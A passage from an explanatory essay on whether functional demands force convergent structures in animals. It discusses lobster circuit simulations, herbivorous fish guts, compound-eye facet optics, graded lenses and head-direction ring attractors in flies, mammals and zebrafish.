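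About 20% of the circuits produced bursts in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then set a stricter test based on recordings from 99 lobsters. A circuit had to fall within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average on each of 15 measures, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. Of all the circuits, 452,516, or 2.2%, passed.

The working circuits included all 150 combinations of cells. Six of the seven synapses covered the full range of strengths, so none of the six was indispensable on its own. The seventh, from the second cell to the third, was weak in 99.9% of the working circuits, and it is also weak in real lobsters. Because the simulation also included circuits that failed, it could separate a feature that the rhythm almost always needs from features that can vary, which a list of successful animals cannot do.

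The percentages depend on the range of strengths tested and on the choice of cells that already behaved realistically, so they don't estimate how likely evolution is to find a working circuit.

A model that works with many settings also does not prove that animals use them. Prinz and colleagues cite experiments that measured currents in the same identified neuron in different animals. The conductances behind those currents, which measure how easily ions flow through the cell membrane, varied severalfold. This is direct evidence of variation in real animals, though some of the spread could be measurement error. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues use their own experiments and models to critically examine the claim that real circuits vary as widely as the model allows. It would be most useful to measure many conductances and the rhythm in the same animal, to see whether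 an unusual value of one conductance goes with a compensating value of another.

### Long guts in fish of many shapes

Some parts of an animal can converge while others do not. *There may be many ways to be an herbivorous fish* (Davis, Hays and colleagues, 2026) examines the Terapontoidei, a group of marine and freshwater fish in which plant-eating has evolved several times. Because plants are poor food and hard to digest, biologists expect plant-eaters to have longer guts, and perhaps deeper or larger bodies to hold them.

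Gut length did converge. After correcting for body size and relatedness, Davis and colleagues found that plant-eaters had longer intestines than omnivores and carnivores (p < 0.001 for each), and that diet accounted for 44% of the variation. They then searched for shared optima with a method that, like SURFACE, uses no information about diet. It found 14 shifts in gut length, 13 of them towards an optimum that another lineage had also reached. This was significantly more convergence than in simulations of random change or of a single optimum for the whole group. With a stricter criterion, the method found only five shifts and one shared optimum, but the lineages at that optimum still included both freshwater and marine plant-eaters.

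Average body shape, by contrast, did not differ significantly between diets (p = 0.08), and neither did the shape of the head, trunk or tail on its own. The convergence measure Ct1 was slightly negative (−0.056). In search.conv, the average angle between plant-eaters was about 83°, and their resemblance was not significant after accounting for time since divergence. The search for shared optima found none under the stricter criterion and a few under the looser one, but those few did not match diet. The plant-eaters also did not converge in size, since some species never reach 13 centimetres and others grow to more than 60.

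The contrast between gut length and body shape is real but weaker than it looks. The convergence tests, Ct1 and search.conv, were applied only to body shape, because search.conv cannot analyse a single trait such as gut length. In a separate analysis, body shape correlated with the proportion of plants in the diet, and the correlation for gut length was not significantly stronger (p = 0.17). Diet therefore seems to have some effect on body shape without making plant-eaters converge on one form.

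The convergence in gut length supports the claim that plant-eating fish usually evolve a longer gut, but *Helotes*, a marine plant-eater, is evidence against the stronger claim that they need a very long one. Its intestine is at least 1.5 times its body length, compared with no more than one body length in its carnivorous relatives and five or more in some other plant-eaters. Davis and colleagues suggest several ways in which fish might manage with different guts, including fermentation, different enzymes and a larger absorbing surface, but did not test them.

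### Easy to reach or the only one that works

Lineages that converge in performance don't necessarily share a structure. Even when they do, other structures might have worked equally well. The lineages may have evolved the same one because their inherited development made it easier to evolve than the alternatives, as happens in Gouldian repetition.

Mechanics can create this kind of bias too. *Strong biomechanical relationships bias the tempo and mode of morphological evolution* reports that, in several kinds of four-bar linkage, the shortest bars have the most influence on the output and evolve fastest. A small change in an influential bar may be the quickest way to a new KT. Lineages could then keep changing the same bar, although changing the others could in principle produce the same KT.

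Camarillo and colleagues tested this idea in 90 species of wrasse and 84 species of cichlid, another family of fish. In wrasses, KT is most sensitive to the length of the maxilla. As expected, wrasses that eat fast-moving prey seem to have evolved towards a shorter maxilla and a higher KT. In cichlids, KT is most sensitive to the lower jaw, but the only clear difference between diets was in the nasal bone, which has little effect on KT. So the bias may explain some repeated changes in wrasses, but it doesn't apply generally.

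The same study found that species with different diets often had similar jaws. Camarillo and colleagues attribute this to many-to-one mapping, but it is closer to the reverse, in which one structure serves several tasks. Broad diet categories could also have hidden some differences. Either way, a jaw shape that recurs among these fish is poor evidence of what any one diet requires.

### Several demands at once

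The examples so far may exaggerate how much freedom animals have, because a structure has to do more than one thing. A jaw has to open fast, close hard and leave room for the eyes, and a circuit has to keep working when the water warms up. Each added demand rules out some structures that meet the others. Speed and Arbuckle point out that even if many structures could perform a function, only a few may have drawbacks small enough for them to evolve often. With enough restrictions, perhaps only one structure would be left.

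In the four-bar model, with three lengths free to vary, one exact requirement leaves a surface of possible jaws, a second usually leaves a curve, and a third leaves isolated points. But real requirements have some tolerance, so each point becomes a region of similar jaws that all work. Real jaws also have many more parts that can vary, including muscles, and Camarillo and colleagues mention a model of fish feeding with 17 bars. Adding requirements will force a single structure only if their number grows faster than the number of parts that can adjust to meet them.

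The number of demands on a part also depends on the rest of the animal. Wrasses and cichlids have a second set of jaws in the throat, which crushes hard prey, so the front jaws mainly have to catch it. A fish without the second set would have to both catch and crush hard prey with its front jaws. The same diet can therefore restrict jaw shape more in one lineage than in another.

Prinz and colleagues put the lobster circuit through a more demanding test by applying 15 requirements at once. This left about a ninth as many working circuits as requiring only the right order of bursts. They then picked three working circuits, one fast, one medium and one slow, and looked for others within 10% of each on all 15 measures. They found between 207 and 633 matches for each, fewer than one in 30,000 of the original circuits. Within these groups, most synapses still ranged from absent to very strong.

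A small set of solutions can span a wide range because the parts compensate for one another. In the jaws above, a longer maxilla works with a longer nasal. Extra demands can rule out nearly every combination of parts and still let each part vary, as long as the others vary with it. A biologist who compared the parts one at a time would miss the relationship between parts that the working structures share. The extra demands did restrict the circuit's first cell, which sets the pace of the rhythm, more directly. The fast, medium and slow groups used different versions of it.

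Robustness may restrict the circuit further. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* describes 100 versions of a similar model, each with different settings but much the same rhythm. The researchers randomly changed either the 27 conductances within the cells or the 7 synaptic ones, and checked whether the rhythm survived. Some versions tolerated much larger changes than others, so selection for robustness would favour some circuits over others that seem to work just as well in stable conditions. All 100 tolerated changes to their synapses better than changes within their cells. This suggests that robustness would restrict the cells more than the synapses, but not that it would leave only one possible circuit.

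The jaw simulations did not include the resources needed to grow bone, and the circuit simulations did not include the energy that neurons use to pump ions back across their membranes. Ranking the 452,516 working circuits by energy use would directly test whether that omission matters. If the few per cent that use the least energy were all alike, energy use could explain why one circuit kept evolving, even though hundreds of thousands of others would work.

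The number of structures that can do a task also depends on how much performance the task demands. In simulations, *Ubiquity of many-to-one mapping in functional traits* found far fewer solutions for extreme values of a property than for moderate ones. Wainwright's lever shows why. If a muscle can pull with at most 8 units of force and a lever can transmit at most all of that force, many combinations deliver 4 units, but only the strongest muscle on the most forceful lever delivers 8.

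## Predictions from physical limits

Few structures perform well near a physical limit, so physics can sometimes support the claim that a task forces a particular structure, even if no one counts how many times that structure evolved independently. Biologists do this with optimality models. They state the task, the physical limits and the trade-offs, calculate the best design, and compare it with animals they did not use to build the model. Like the proof of the good regulator theorem, the calculation also covers designs that never evolved, but only those the model includes. Biologists can also be wrong about what an animal needs.

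### The size of an insect's facets

An insect's compound eye is a dome of small lenses, called facets, each pointing in a slightly different direction. In an apposition eye, the type that bees and many other day-active insects have, each facet provides one point of the image. Smaller facets allow an eye of a given size to have more points, but they also make each point blurrier because light diffracts, or spreads out, as it passes through a small opening.

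A facet of diameter *D* blurs light of wavelength λ over an angle of about λ/*D*. On an eye of radius *R*, neighbouring facets point about *D*/*R* apart. (Both angles are in radians, and one radian is about 57°.) If the two effects combine like independent errors, the finest detail the eye can resolve is about

√((λ/*D*)² + (*D*/*R*)²)

This is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives *D* = √(λ*R*). For green light with a wavelength of 0.5 micrometres (µm) and an eye with a radius of 1 millimetre, the best facet width is about 22 µm.

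| Radius of eye | Best facet diameter | Angle between facets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 mm | 11 µm | 2.6° |
| 1 mm | 22 µm | 1.3° |
| 4 mm | 45 µm | 0.64° |
| 5.9 m | 1.7 mm | 0.017° |

Arnulph Mallock pointed out in 1894 that diffraction limits insect vision, and in 1952 the physiologist Horace Barlow used this limit to predict facet size. *The design of compound eyes* (2010) explains that diffraction is a much worse problem for compound eyes than for ours because each lens is so small. Barlow compared his prediction with bees, wasps and their relatives, and found that facet diameter increased roughly with the square root of eye size. For a honeybee, with an eye radius of roughly 1.2 mm, his formula gives a facet diameter of about 24 µm, and published facet sizes range from about 20 to 30 µm.

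All these insects inherited compound eyes. That alone would not make their facets follow a square-root rule, but the way eyes grow might. Under the formula, doubling the eye's radius should double the number of facets and make each one 41% wider. *Bumblebee visual allometry results in locally improved resolution and globally improved sensitivity* reports that larger bumblebees have more facets and wider ones, as do larger individuals of some ants. In several other ant species, larger individuals mainly have more facets. Insects can therefore grow their eyes in different ways. This makes the rule less likely to be a by-product of growth, but it also means that not every species follows it.

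The optimum is also fairly flat, so in an eye with a radius of 1 millimetre, any facet between 17 and 30 µm wide gives a resolution within about 9% of the best. Diffraction therefore narrows the range of good designs but does not determine a single one.

The formula is more restrictive for very sharp vision. The last row of the table is for an angle of one sixtieth of a degree, about the finest detail humans can see. A compound eye that sharp in every direction would need a radius of nearly 6 metres. It could be smaller if only one patch were that sharp, as in a human eye, but it would still be far too big for an insect. A single lens only about 1.7 millimetres wide can resolve the same detail. Physics therefore rules out an apposition eye for any animal of ordinary size that needs to see as sharply as we do. We could not establish this by counting separately evolved camera eyes, however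 many there were. Physics does not require a camera eye, however, since a curved mirror can also form a sharp image.

### Dim light, fast flight and the cost of photoreceptors

Besides diffraction, random variation in photon arrivals limits vision. The number of photons that reach a photoreceptor in a given time varies by about the square root of the average. A photoreceptor that catches 10,000 photons therefore measures brightness to within about 1%, while one that catches 100 measures it to within about 10%. In dim light, an insect may see better with wider facets, which collect more light, even though it then has fewer of them.

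The physicist Allan Snyder and his colleagues added photon noise and movement to the theory in the 1970s. *A formative journal for a formative career*, a vision scientist's memoir, calls Snyder's 1977 paper "the mathematical basis of visual ecology in compound eyes". Biologists now compare eyes using the eye parameter, *p*, the facet diameter multiplied by the angle between neighbouring facets in radians. The formula above makes *p* equal to the wavelength, 0.5 µm. *Body size limits dim-light foraging activity in stingless bees* puts the diffraction limit at about 0.3 µm, close to the value at which the facets capture all the detail their lenses transmit. Eyes with higher values are more sensitive to light.

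Snyder's theory predicts a larger *p* in dim light. The nocturnal bee *Megalopta genalis* fits this prediction. Its facets are up to about 36 µm wide, although its body is about the size of a honeybee's.

Day-active insects do not always match the simple formula either. *Synchrotron‐source micro‐x‐ray computed tomography for examining butterfly eyes* compares the angle between facets with the resolving power of each lens. All the butterfly species had average ratios near the theoretical optimum, but in large parts of each eye the angle between facets was too large to capture all the available detail. An average near the optimum therefore does not show that the whole eye fits the prediction.

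In the same study, Snyder's team calculated a ratio of 2.13 for the housefly, *Musca*. This corresponds to a *p* of about 1.3 µm, so its facets are about 1.6 times as wide as the simple formula predicts for its eye radius. Movement could explain much of the difference. If a fly turns at 200° per second and its photoreceptors take 10 milliseconds to respond, the image smears across 2°, so spacing the facets less than 2° apart gains little. Snyder's team found that the housefly's ratio was closer to the optimum once they allowed for movement.

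Facets also compete with photoreceptors for space and energy. Heras and Laughlin (2026), in *Investments in photoreceptors compete with investments in optics to determine eye design*, calculated how an eye should divide a fixed amount of resources between the two. They measured resources mainly by volume, with an added amount for the energy photoreceptors use. Longer photoreceptors give a cleaner signal because they contain more microvilli, but in bright daylight the signal-to-noise ratio increases only with the square root of the number of microvilli, so doubling the ratio takes four times as many.

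In a compound eye with a radius of 1 millimetre and facets 22 µm wide, the layer of lenses and supporting tissue is about 59 µm thick. If the photoreceptors behind it are 250 µm long, they take up about 75% of the eye's volume, even without counting the energy they use. Heras and Laughlin found that photoreceptors occupy 40% to 80% of the volume in the compound eyes of day-active insects, and concluded that an efficient eye must devote a large share of its resources to them. An optimum calculated from optics alone therefore omits much of the space and energy an eye needs.

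### A lens that works underwater

In air, the cornea at the front of a human eye does most of the focusing, because light bends sharply as it passes from air into tissue. The amount of bending depends on the difference in refractive index, a measure of how much a material slows light. Air has an index of 1, and the fluid behind the cornea has an index of about 1.34, close to that of water. *Engineering for a clear image* explains that the cornea therefore loses its focusing power underwater, so the lens has to focus the light. A spherical shape gives the lens the most focusing power.

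A uniform sphere is still not powerful enough. If *r* is its radius and *n* is its refractive index divided by that of the surrounding fluid, its focal length, measured from its centre, is

*f* = *nr* / (2(*n* − 1))

The densest lens proteins have a refractive index of about 1.52, so *n* is about 1.13 and the focal length is about 4.2 radii. A focal length of 2.5 radii would require an index of about 1.68, which is higher than that of any known lens protein. A longer focal length requires a larger eye and spreads the light over a larger area, so the image at 4.2 radii would be only about a third as bright as at 2.5.

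Even a sphere with an index of 1.68 would form a blurred image because of spherical aberration. Light that passes near its edge bends too strongly and focuses closer to the lens than light that passes near the centre.

A graded lens solves both problems. Its refractive index is highest at the centre and falls gradually towards the edge, so light bends throughout the lens as well as at its surfaces, which shortens the focal length. Because the outer layers have a lower index, light passing near the edge bends less than it would in a uniform sphere of the same power and can reach the same focus as the central light. In aquatic eyes, the focal length is typically 2.55 times the lens radius, known as Matthiessen's ratio.

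Fish and cephalopods evolved graded lenses separately. Their main lens proteins are unrelated (see the section on eye anatomy). A partition divides the octopus lens into front and back parts, according to *The Eye of the Common Octopus (Octopus vulgaris)*, while a fish lens is undivided. *Membrane structures and functional correlates in the bi-segmented eye lens* reports that mammal and cephalopod lenses both grow by adding concentric layers of cells. Layered growth may make a gradient easier to evolve, but each lineage still had to arrange different proteins into the right gradient.

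The calculation is better evidence that a task requires a structure than two independent origins alone, because it shows why the alternatives fail. However, the figure of 2.55 is best established in fish. According to the octopus study, nobody had measured the lens of *Octopus vulgaris*, which may be slightly flattened like those of other cephalopods.

Fish also provide a test of how the gradient should change as a lens grows. In 1983, Fernald and Wright suggested that the hard core would have to stay at a fixed proportion of the lens's diameter to keep the image sharp. *Species independence of eye lens dimensions in teleosts and elasmobranchs* reports a proportion of 0.69 across a wide range of sizes, in both bony fish and the group that includes sharks. This supports the prediction. The agreement between the two groups is weaker evidence, because both inherited their lens from an early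 vertebrate.

The requirement for a graded sphere also applies only to underwater eyes that use one protein lens to form a sharp, bright image in a small space. Scallops use mirrors, and the copepod *Pontella*, a tiny crustacean, has an eye with three lenses in a row that together reduce spherical aberration. Some animals with lenses do not need much sharpness. *Hunting in Bioluminescent Light* estimates that the lens eyes of one box jellyfish resolve only details 10° to 20° apart.

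### Fly neurons and natural contrasts

The response of a nerve cell also has physical limits. Its voltage can vary only within a certain range, and noise makes nearby voltages hard to tell apart. If the noise is the same throughout the range, the cell can transmit the most information by using every part of the range equally often. It should therefore respond to a contrast *c* as follows:

response to *c* = full voltage range × share of natural contrasts below *c*

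If half of all natural contrasts fall in a narrow band, the cell should use half of its voltage range for that band. A small difference between two common contrasts would then change the cell's voltage more than the same difference between two rare ones.

Laughlin (1981), in *A simple coding procedure enhances a neuron's information capacity*, tested this in flies. He measured how often different contrasts occurred in the lakeside vegetation where the flies lived, and used these measurements to predict the response curve of cells that receive signals directly from the photoreceptors. When he recorded from these cells, their response curve was very close to the prediction. The match is impressive because the shape of the predicted curve came from the contrast measurements, so he could not adjust it to fit the cells.

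In *Real and optimal neural images in early vision*, van Hateren (1992) extended this approach to how fly neurons combine signals across space and time. The theory agreed well with recordings, but it used a fixed filter for each background light level, while the real cells adjusted to local brightness within tens of milliseconds.

Other researchers found that a motion-sensitive neuron in the fly rescales its response curve when the range of velocities changes. This supports the principle, because a neuron matched to its surroundings should change when they do. But it means that flies need not have evolved one fixed curve for the scenes they usually see. The calculation specifies how a cell should respond, but not which channels or connections produce the response, so it is stronger evidence that the task forces a response curve than that it forces a particular circuit. Theorists have also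 applied optimality models to the spacing of grid cells, which a later section covers.

### Routes to an eye

A lineage may be unable to evolve the best possible structure. Nilsson and Pelger (1994), in *A pessimistic estimate of the time required for an eye to evolve*, asked how long selection would need to turn a flat patch of light-sensitive cells into a camera eye with a graded lens. They laid out a sequence of forms in which every small change improved the eye's ability to detect spatial detail, and calculated that the full sequence required 1,829 changes of 1%.

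Compounded, those changes amount to a factor of 1.01^1,829, or about 80 million. Nilsson and Pelger assumed that selection changed the eye by only 0.005% per generation, so the number of generations is

ln(80 million) / ln(1.00005) ≈ 364,000

With one generation a year, Nilsson and Pelger's whole sequence would take less than half a million years. *The Evolution of Complex Organs* points out that this was a theoretical model, although people often call it a simulation. No population of virtual animals found the route. *Exploring the Tempo of Eye Evolution through a Web Interface Application* reports preliminary analyses that support the estimate, but notes that the model covers only the shape of the eye and omits the nerve circuits needed to use it. Nilsson and Pelger made a good case that a gradual route exists and could be fast, but did not look for routes to other kinds of eye.

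*What if eye...?* (Tiwary, Young and colleagues, 2025) simulated the evolution of eyes, starting with virtual animals that had a single eye with one photoreceptor. In each generation, a search program produced 16 animals with altered eyes. Each animal learned its task from scratch by trial and error, and the program used their scores to choose the next generation. Lauren Sumner-Rooney, an evolutionary biologist who was not involved in the study, said this "much more closely approximates how biology really works" than older models that simulated vision in isolation (MIT Media Lab, *Why have so many different eyes evolved?*).

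Different tasks produced different eyes. Agents that had to move quickly through a maze evolved seven eyes spread around the body, each with four photoreceptors. Agents that had to pick out one of three similar spheres evolved two forward-facing eyes, each with 225 photoreceptors in a 15-by-15 grid. The researchers ran each experiment five times with different random seeds to check that the outcome was not due to chance.

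In another experiment with the sphere task, the agents could at first change only the size of their pupils. They evolved small pupils, which made the image sharper but darker, and their performance levelled off. After 30 generations, Tiwary and colleagues also let them evolve a lens. Performance initially dropped, but the agents then evolved focusing lenses and larger pupils, which gave them a sharp image and more light. The agents were not rewarded for having a lens, so this is good evidence that the task favours a lens over a pinhole.

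The designers still determined much of what could evolve. They chose the rewards, gave every agent a spherical body with eyes around its equator, and required the left and right sides to match. In the maze, agents could add photoreceptors only in a horizontal row, so the single rows they evolved resulted partly from the rules. The lens was a 4-by-4 grid of adjustable values, and its refractive index could reach 2.0, far above that of any lens protein. Rerunning the experiment with new random seeds can show whether a result depended on chance, but every run has the same rules, just as related lineages share a developmental system.

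The maze result also changed between versions of the study. In a preprint, Tiwary and colleagues reported ten "compound-type" eyes. The published version reports seven and compares them with the unusual eyes of Strepsiptera, a group of parasitic insects, because most compound eyes capture only one point of the image per facet. It keeps the broad contrast between eyes spread around the body and sharp eyes facing forwards, but drops the resemblance to a typical insect eye. Tiwary and colleagues suggest, plausibly but without testing it, that ordinary compound eyes did worse because the simulation left out factors such as how tightly facets pack together.

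### Goals chosen after the fact

In 1979, Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin objected that biologists could always find a way to call a trait optimal. If one explanation failed, they tried another. If a trait was not best for any single job, they called it a compromise between several. A biologist could excuse eye facets that are too wide by saying the insect needs more light, and facets that are too narrow by saying it needs sharper vision.

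The choice of inputs can also make a prediction look better than it is. For the honeybee, using a radius of 3 millimetres and violet light instead of 1.2 millimetres and green light raises the predicted facet size from 24 to 35 µm. Either figure could pass for reasonable agreement with facets of 20 to 30 µm. Adding movement to explain the housefly's eye raises a similar problem, because the formula *D* = √(*pR*) will fit any eye if biologists choose a new value of *p* for every species.

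In 1978, before Gould and Lewontin published their essay, John Maynard Smith replied to similar criticism of optimality models. He argued that such models test particular assumptions about what selection favours and what limits it, not whether nature is optimal. This is a good reply when the assumptions lead to a precise prediction that could fail and biologists test it on species they did not use to choose the assumptions. For compound eyes, they could estimate how *p* depends on light and flight speed in bees and then predict facet sizes in moths. According to the butterfly study, species active at dusk or at night still need to be measured to check Snyder's prediction for dim light.

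Heras and Laughlin acknowledge that how much energy photoreceptors use is poorly known, and they model a range of values from zero to above their highest estimate for blowflies. Their model can explain why photoreceptors are longer in eyes with sharper vision, a trend they found in day-active insects. But earlier studies had already measured this relationship in two compound eyes, so the prediction was not entirely new.

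Simulations also need to be tested against real animals. *Paleoinspired Vision* (2024) simulates the evolution of colour vision and examines whether the number of opsins and the wavelengths they detect move towards those of real animals. It presents the simulation as a test of hypotheses about vision, not as a reconstruction of evolutionary history. The comparison is informative only if the researchers did not use those animals to tune the simulation.

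Gould and Lewontin's objection applies less to the underwater lens than to facet size. Chemists can measure the refractive index of proteins without studying eyes, so a biologist cannot raise it to make the theory fit. A biologist could still be wrong about whether a particular animal needs a sharp image, but behavioural tests can check that separately.

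## Head-direction circuits in flies, fish and mammals

Many animals can keep track of which way they are facing, even in the dark. In the 1990s, theorists trying to explain this ability in rats proposed a circuit called a ring attractor, in which the position of a single bump of neural activity stores the animal's heading. Researchers have since found such a bump in fruit flies and zebrafish. Insects and vertebrates have evolved separately for more than half a billion years, so the match could mean that few other circuits can do the task. But both groups could also have inherited the circuit from a common ancestor, and some of the experiments might have shown a ring even if the underlying circuit were different.

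### How a ring attractor works

Without landmarks, an animal has to work out its heading from its own movements. If it turns left at 20° per second for 3 seconds, its heading changes by 60°. Its brain has to keep its estimate of the heading steady while the animal is still and change it by the right amount during a turn. Small errors add up, so animals also use landmarks to correct the estimate when they can.

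In a simple model of a head-direction circuit, neurons are arranged in a circle, and each is most active when the animal faces a particular direction. Neurons that prefer similar directions excite one another and inhibit those that prefer different ones. If these connections are strong enough, a group of neighbours keeps itself active and silences the rest. This single bump of activity can rest anywhere on the circle because the wiring is the same all the way round.

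The network is an attractor because a distorted bump returns to its usual shape. A bump pushed sideways stays where it ends up, so during a turn the network needs an input that moves the bump round the circle at a speed proportional to the animal's turning speed.

Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, model such a network with an equation that, in slightly different notation, is

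τ d*h*ⱼ/d*t* = −*h*ⱼ + (1/*N*) Σₖ [*a* cos(θⱼ − θₖ) − *b* + *v* sin(θⱼ − θₖ)] *r*(*h*ₖ) + *c*

Here *h*ⱼ is the total input to neuron *j*, θⱼ is its preferred direction, *N* is the number of neurons, and τ sets how quickly they respond. A neuron's activity, *r*(*h*), equals its input when the input is positive and is zero otherwise. The cosine term provides the local excitation, *b* is the broad inhibition, and *c* is a constant input to every neuron. The sine term depends on the turning signal, *v*.

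When *v* is zero, input from the cosine term peaks at the centre of the bump and holds the bump in place. The sine term moves the bump when *v* is not zero, by adding input on one side and removing it on the other. For a bump of fixed shape in a large network, the equation gives a speed of *v*/(*a*τ) radians per second. If *a* is 4 and τ is 0.1 seconds, a turning signal of 0.4 moves the bump at 1 radian (about 57°) per second.

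### A ring of states

Suppose a network has a different state for each heading, and its state changes smoothly as the animal turns. After a full turn the animal faces its original direction, so the network must return to its original state. The states therefore form a closed loop that never crosses itself, which is topologically a ring. This is true of any brain or machine that meets these conditions.

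The ring is made of patterns of activity, and the neurons themselves can be anywhere. Two neurons with activities of 1 + cos θ and 1 + sin θ trace out a circle as the heading θ changes, even though two cells cannot be physically arranged in a ring. A system can also track heading without a ring of activity if its state does not change smoothly with heading. For example, a phone can store its heading as a binary number and update it from a motion sensor, and many of the digits change at once when the number goes from 359 to 0.

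The same ring attractor equation can describe different wiring. In the equation as written, the turning signal changes the strength of every connection within one ring, but Noorman and colleagues note that two extra rings of neurons could produce the same effect by pushing the bump in opposite directions.

A ring of states is therefore weak evidence of a ring attractor. If neurons merely responded to the position of a lamp, their activity would also trace out a ring as the animal turned. To show that a circuit is a ring attractor, researchers need evidence that it keeps its activity on the ring by itself when nothing outside the brain indicates the heading.

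### The compass in a fly's brain

Seelig and Jayaraman (2015), in *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration*, found the bump in fruit flies. Each fly walked on a ball inside a virtual arena with its head fixed in place, while a microscope recorded calcium signals from its active neurons. These neurons have branches in the ellipsoid body, a doughnut-shaped structure in the centre of the brain. According to *Spatial Navigation and the Central Complex*, the branches divide the structure into 16 wedges, and the bump covered about 5 or 6 of them.

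As the fly turned, the bump moved round the ellipsoid body. It followed visual landmarks when they were present, kept tracking the fly's turns in darkness, and persisted when the fly stood still in the dark. The last two results matter most because no outside signal was available to keep the bump in place.

In 2017 Sung Soo Kim and colleagues used light to activate these neurons at a chosen place, which replaced the existing bump with an artificial one. The circuit then maintained the new bump. Pisokas, Heinze and Webb report in *The head direction circuit of two insect species* (2020) that Kim's team concluded a ring attractor with local excitation and uniform inhibition best explained the results.

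Two studies published in 2017 identified neurons that move the bump. *A neuronal circuit architecture for angular integration in Drosophila* (Green, Adachi and colleagues) describes one set that shifts it clockwise and another that shifts it anticlockwise. These neurons respond to both the fly's heading and its turning. They receive signals from the compass neurons and send signals back to positions slightly further round the ring. *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* explains how this loop lets the bump track the fly's heading in darkness.

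*A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* (Hulse, Haberkern and colleagues, 2021) gives the first complete wiring diagram of the central complex, the brain region that contains the ellipsoid body. The wiring fits a ring attractor in which separate neurons shift the bump. *Coordination through Inhibition* reports that, in freely moving flies, disrupting the part of the circuit that stabilises the bump and disrupting the part that updates it impair orientation memory in different ways.

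William Skaggs and colleagues proposed the two sets of shifting neurons in 1994 to explain head direction in rats. Their model also required the connections from visual neurons to change with experience, so that the compass could learn new landmarks. In Nautilus' *The Brain Cells That Guide Animals*, the neurobiologist Yvette Fisher says her team's work on flies supports this requirement. These successes are more impressive than a resemblance noticed afterwards, because the theorists designed the model for rats.

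### Head-direction cells in mammals

In 1990 Jeffrey Taube, Robert Muller and James Ranck described head-direction cells in the postsubiculum, part of the rat's cortex. Each cell fires when the rat faces a particular direction, wherever the rat is in the enclosure. Researchers have since found such cells in several other parts of the mammalian brain. Most recordings come from small laboratory enclosures, but Palgi, Ray and colleagues recorded the cells in bats flying outdoors on a remote oceanic island (*Head-direction cells as a neural compass in bats navigating outdoors*, 2025).

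Sleep is a good test of whether these cells form an attractor, because a sleeping animal receives little information about its heading. In 2019 Rishidev Chaudhuri and colleagues recovered a ring from the activity of mouse head-direction cells without using the animal's measured heading, and found the same ring during rapid-eye-movement (REM) sleep. *Local origin of excitatory–inhibitory tuning equivalence in a cortical network* reports a similar result in the mouse postsubiculum. During REM sleep, activity drifted around the ring as if the mouse were turning, and the cells kept the directional tuning they had when it was awake.

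This is good evidence that connections inside the brain keep the cells coordinated, but it does not show how the cells are connected. Noorman and colleagues note that nobody has yet been able to measure the wiring pattern between mammalian head-direction cells. The evidence in mammals is mostly about activity, while the fly evidence also covers wiring.

Some mammalian head-direction cells may not belong to a ring attractor. If one ring attractor controlled every cell, all their preferred directions would rotate together when landmarks moved. In *Non-rhythmic head-direction cells in the parahippocampal region*, Kornienko, Latuske and colleagues tested mice in two-minute trials with changing patterns of lights on the walls, and concluded that attractor dynamics do not constrain one class of cell.

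It is also unclear how much a mammal needs the circuit to find its way. Dudchenko concludes in a review that damage to the circuit only modestly impairs spatial behaviour. Other studies report that rodents navigate worse after losing head-direction cells. Animals can often navigate by landmarks or familiar routes, so even if a ring attractor were the only way a brain could store a heading, it might not be essential for navigation.

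### Inhibitory neurons in zebrafish

Zebrafish provide evidence about vertebrate wiring. For *Neural dynamics and architecture of the heading direction circuit in zebrafish* (2023), Petrucco, Lavian and colleagues recorded from the front of the hindbrain in 31 larvae, about a week old, that could move their tails but not their heads. In each fish, the team found roughly 50 to 100 neurons with a bump of activity that moved when the fish tried to turn and otherwise stayed in place for tens of seconds.

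A single turning swim typically moved the bump by about 47°, close to the angle a freely swimming larva turns. The bump rotated in the opposite direction to the turn, so in a freely moving fish it would keep pointing in the same direction in the outside world. Neither vision nor the sense of balance could explain the bump's movement, because it also happened in darkness and the head never moved. Petrucco and colleagues think the circuit mainly uses copies of the brain's commands to the tail.

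They then traced 19 neurons of this type through electron microscope images of another larva. The neurons connect in the interpeduncular nucleus, a structure lower in the brain, and their layout suggests that neurons preferring opposite directions inhibit each other. This would stabilise the bump much as the broad inhibition in the model does.

All the recorded neurons were inhibitory, but a ring attractor does not need neurons that excite their neighbours. In the equation above, if *b* is at least as large as *a*, every connection is inhibitory when the fish is still. Neighbours inhibit each other least, opposite neurons inhibit each other most, and the constant input *c* supplies the excitation. A bump can form and persist under these conditions. The team recorded from fish in which only inhibitory neurons carried the fluorescent marker, so excitatory neurons could also take part.

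Petrucco and colleagues found no effect of visual feedback on the bump. *A framework for constructing insect steering circuits* cites later work showing that these cells do receive visual input, through connections as flexible as those in flies.

### One ring or three

The zebrafish heading neurons appeared to form one ring, while flies have three anatomically separate ones. A single ring could work by the mechanism Kechen Zhang proposed in 1996, in which turning changes the strength of the connections. In that case, fish and flies would have a similar bump of activity but move it in different ways.

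Mei, Lavian and colleagues (2026), in *A multi-ring shifter network computes head direction in zebrafish*, tested this by looking for a preference for one direction of turning. In a circuit with shifting neurons, some cells must be more active during clockwise turns and others during anticlockwise turns. In Zhang's original model, heading neurons have no such preference. The team fitted each neuron's activity with the equation

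activity = β₁|ω| + β₂ω + β₃ cos(Δθ) + baseline

where ω is the turning velocity and Δθ is the difference between the current heading and the one the cell prefers. A positive β₂ means that the cell prefers anticlockwise turns, and a negative one means that it prefers clockwise turns.

The researchers first tested the method on data from 14 flies for which they already knew which ring each signal came from. When the method assigned a signal to one of the two shifting rings, it was right about 80% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. For the central ring, it was right 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

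Mei and colleagues then applied it to earlier recordings from 27 zebrafish. About 34% of the heading cells preferred clockwise turns and 33% preferred anticlockwise turns. They concluded that the fish have three rings too, with the cells mixed together in one place. Clockwise cells were slightly more common on the right side of the brain, and anticlockwise cells on the left.

The cells' preference for one direction of turning is better evidence than the equal numbers of the two types, because Zhang's original model does not predict the preference. A fish's brain has similar left and right halves, so if some of its heading cells preferred one direction for any reason, about as many would probably prefer the other. But Mei and colleagues acknowledge that signals from nearby neurons could have leaked into the recordings, and that a more elaborate version of Zhang's model could produce the same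 preferences as a side effect. They suggest testing their account by tracing the connections and switching groups of cells on or off.

### Counting the origins

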